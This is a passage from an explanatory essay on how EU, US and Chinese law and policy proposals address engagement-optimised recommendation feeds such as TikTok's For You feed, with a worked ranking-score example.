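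On 10 July the Commission made similar findings about Meta, which Meta disputes. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) proposes turning off autoplay and endless scrolling by default and making the recommender system "less engagement-oriented". The announcement gives no way to measure how engagement-oriented a system is. Meta could lower the weight on viewing time, add a term for survey answers, or do both, and still disagree with the Commission about whether it had done enough.

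The findings of 6 November concern how TikTok ranks videos in its For You feed. The Commission objects that TikTok treats watching or liking a video as a reason to show more of the same, even when the subject is weight loss or sadness. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that viewing time outweighs users' explicit requests to see less of something. The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a recommendation signal, make controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly.

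Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials said the accusation against TikTok was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose to focus on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as people describing what they eat in a day. The officials argued that such videos could do harm when someone sees hundreds or thousands of them. They also said that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

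TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented how its platform works, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos*. TikTok also said that users directly control what they see. The Commission has kept its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge who is right. The test-account audits described earlier partly support the Commission's findings, but they do not show how often real users have the same experience.

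### A ranking score without viewing time

Suppose that a video's ranking score is

0.02 × expected seconds watched + P(like) − 2 × P("not interested")

Ana has been trying to avoid diet videos but tends to watch them to the end. In the invented example below, the system compares a diet video with one about bicycle repair.

| | Diet video | Bicycle video |
|---|---|---|
| Expected viewing time | 40 seconds | 15 seconds |
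| Chance of a like | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Chance of "not interested" | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Score with viewing time | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Score without viewing time | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Score with viewing time, and "not interested" weighted at 5 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The bicycle video ranks first if the platform removes viewing time from the score, or if it keeps viewing time and raises the weight on "not interested" from 2 to 5. But Ana might stop pressing that button because it never seems to help. If the predicted chance that she will press it on a diet video then fell to 0.02, the weight would have to exceed 44 to put the bicycle video first. A platform could avoid this problem by treating her earlier presses as a lasting instruction to show fewer diet videos, whatever the model predicts she will press next.

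"Disabling" viewing time could also mean different things. If TikTok removed it only from the formula, the model could still use Ana's viewing history to predict what she will like, and the candidate search could still find videos like those she had watched. To stop viewing time from influencing her feed at all, TikTok would also have to remove it from the records that the model and the search use.

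The change would make feeds less relevant for the many people who watch without ever tapping anything. It would give more weight to likes and shares, which come disproportionately from the most active users. TikTok would also need another defence against misleading titles, the problem that led YouTube to adopt viewing time.

None of this would directly limit repetition, because the formula scores each video separately. If Ana liked diet videos instead of merely watching them, her feed could still fill with them. A daily cap on how many videos a person sees about one sensitive subject would address the Commission's complaint more directly. TikTok already tries to vary its feed, but the Commission considers those measures ineffective.

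### Has any of this become binding?

None of the three findings had become final by early December 2026. The companies can examine the evidence, reply and offer changes before the Commission decides whether to fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. By early December, the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings under the DSA and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). The fine on X concerned its blue ticks, its archive of adverts and researchers' access to data, not its ranking.

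A case can also end without a ruling. Meta recently settled a separate case by promising to let people report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. If TikTok settles too, its promises could change how it ranks content without any decision on whether the DSA allows the Commission to demand such changes.

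Some lawyers doubt the legal basis of the Meta findings. Verfassungsblog's commentary *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls it "contestable" and says the findings are easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. The DSA's general wording lets the Commission act against risks legislators did not foresee, but it also leaves companies unsure which objective would be lawful.

A proposed law would be more specific about children. The Commission presented the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026, and Martin reports that it would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Much would depend on the word "solely". If courts read it literally, a platform might comply by adding one survey-based term with a tiny weight. The proposal would build on existing guidelines. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of advice on protecting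 minors under the DSA, which includes adapting recommender systems to reduce their exposure to harmful content, according to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*

The Commission has taken a different approach to advertising. On 3 December it preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough against scam adverts. An investigation had identified millions of them, shown billions of times in the EU. WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* reports that the Commission wants better checks on who is behind each advert and easier ways to report scams. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam adverts in the past year. These measures could keep more fraudsters out of the auction, but they would not change the auction's formula.

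### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

In the United States, people who say a feed harmed them have mostly sued under negligence and consumer protection laws. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. Her lawyers focused on design features, including endless scrolling and autoplay, rather than the content of particular videos. Both companies disputed the verdict, and appeals courts may have to decide whether the law allows such claims. Even if the verdict stands, it compensates one person for past harm and includes no requirements for how either company ranks content.

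Five months later Meta settled a lawsuit by most US states, which had accused it of designing features to hook children and concealing its research on the harm. Reports differ on the total, which TechCentral.ie puts at nearly $16.7 billion, or about 24 days of Meta's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. A payment of this size gives Meta a reason to avoid similar claims, but it does not by itself change what the ranking maximises. That would require terms that restrict which actions the ranking predicts or how it weights them. A time limit, for example, could end Ana's session after an hour without changing any video's score.

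TikTok's settlement with Alabama in September appears to be of the second kind. TikTok agreed to pay at least $100 million and introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). European officials told reporters that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own findings, though the officials had an interest in making their own case look more ambitious.

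### State laws on children's feeds

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict what they call addictive feeds for people under 18 unless a parent consents. Broadly, these are feeds that select or order posts using information associated with the user or their device. Platforms may still show children search results and posts from accounts they follow.

These laws restrict the data a ranking can use but not its objective. Such a rule would address the problem the Commission describes by barring a platform from showing a 15-year-old diet videos on the basis that she had lingered on others. The platform could still rank posts by their popularity with all users, and so continue to favour whatever attracts the most reactions. It could also show the newest posts first, which on Facebook in 2020 reduced uncivil content but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources.

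The companies and their trade group, NetChoice, argue that the laws violate freedom of speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court allowed California to enforce most of its law while the case continued, including the restrictions on feeds, but blocked a rule on displaying the number of likes. Google, Meta and TikTok sued California in November 2026 over a law on "addictive features" for under-16s, according to *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* (Holt, 2026).

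### Free speech and platform immunity

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and the companies argue that it protects their choice of which posts to show. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. But it left open whether the same applies to algorithms that respond solely to how users behave online.

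A feed that maximised only predicted engagement might therefore have less protection than one that also penalised false or hateful posts, because only the second clearly expresses the company's judgement. Real feeds combine engagement prediction with content rules. X, for example, gives weight to replies when ranking posts and uses filters to enforce its rules about violence and spam. A court would have to decide whether a law interferes with the company's judgements or only with its use of behavioural data.

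The other main defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else provided. Appeals courts disagree about whether this covers recommendations. One held in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) that it did, but another held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and so not covered. The second case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a dangerous challenge.

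Companies sometimes call a feed their own speech under the First Amendment but other people's speech under Section 230. These positions are less contradictory than critics claim, because a newspaper's selection of readers' letters is its own expression even though the letters are not. Still, *Anderson* shows the risk of the First Amendment argument for platforms, since the more a court regards ranking as the company's speech, the more easily it may hold the company responsible for it.

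### China's rules

China explicitly regulates the purpose of recommendation algorithms. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, forbid companies to use models that induce addiction or excessive spending. Companies must explain the basic principles of their systems and let users switch off personalised recommendations or delete the personal labels used to target them. Services that can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the government.

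The option to switch off personalisation resembles the one in Article 38 of the DSA, but the Chinese rules also require companies to promote "mainstream values" and display approved kinds of content prominently, for example on home pages and in lists of popular searches. In a ranking score, this amounts to a bonus for content that the authorities like. A democracy could adopt the ban on inducing addiction without that bonus. But the Chinese example shows that a government with the power to dictate parts of a ranking score can use it to control political speech as well as to protect users.

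### "Better Feeds"

In 2025, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Better Feeds*, which recommends that platforms optimise for "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that match what people want when they think ahead. This goal is close to what a user's reflective side would judge best in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. The proposals would not ban personalisation or set out a list of favoured content.

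The institute wants platforms to publish the data and weights their recommender systems use, and the measures they use to judge long-term value and reward product teams. The reward measures matter because a team whose bonus depends on viewing time has a reason to undo any change that makes people watch less. The institute also wants platforms to offer users a choice of feeds, including one designed for long-term value, and to give minors that one by default.

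Platforms would also have to run long holdout experiments, publish the overall results and let independent auditors check them. A regulator could then see whether a change had improved people's lives, rather than rely on the company's description of the change. But each company would still choose how to measure long-term value. If it chose the number of people who return after a year, it could count a compulsive habit as a success.

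Holdouts can also leave people without protection. Martin relays a Bloomberg report about a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review, he was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The changes might not have saved him, but the case suggests that a law requiring holdouts should say when a company must end one early and which safeguards it may not withhold from children.

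### Should the law regulate what a feed maximises?

Free speech is a stronger objection to rules that require someone to judge what posts say. If the law required false posts to be penalised, someone would have to decide which posts are false, and a government could abuse that power. A rule against using viewing time to rank content would apply equally to every opinion, and no official would have to judge what anyone says. It would still affect some creators more than others, and those who make long videos might lose viewers.

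Enforcement is harder, because a company barred from using viewing time could instead predict whether someone will finish a video or scroll past it, which measures almost the same thing. Regulators could ban these substitutes too, but engineers would find others. The Commission's alternative is to test what the feed shows. One official told reporters that investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Such tests are harder to evade if the company cannot recognise the test accounts. But a company needs to know in advance what result counts as compliance, such as a maximum share of videos about one subject in a day's viewing. Regulators could publish that standard and still keep the test accounts secret.

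The size of the benefit to people is also uncertain. The experiments described earlier found at most small average effects on wellbeing. Most involved adults, and none removed viewing time from teenagers' feeds and measured their health afterwards. A regulator that made this change permanent across the EU would be relying on a plausible mechanism and on evidence that nobody outside the case can check. It could instead require TikTok to introduce the change first in a few randomly chosen regions, while protecting users everywhere from the most harmful repetition. A year's results would show whether young people slept better and saw fewer diet videos, or moved to another app.
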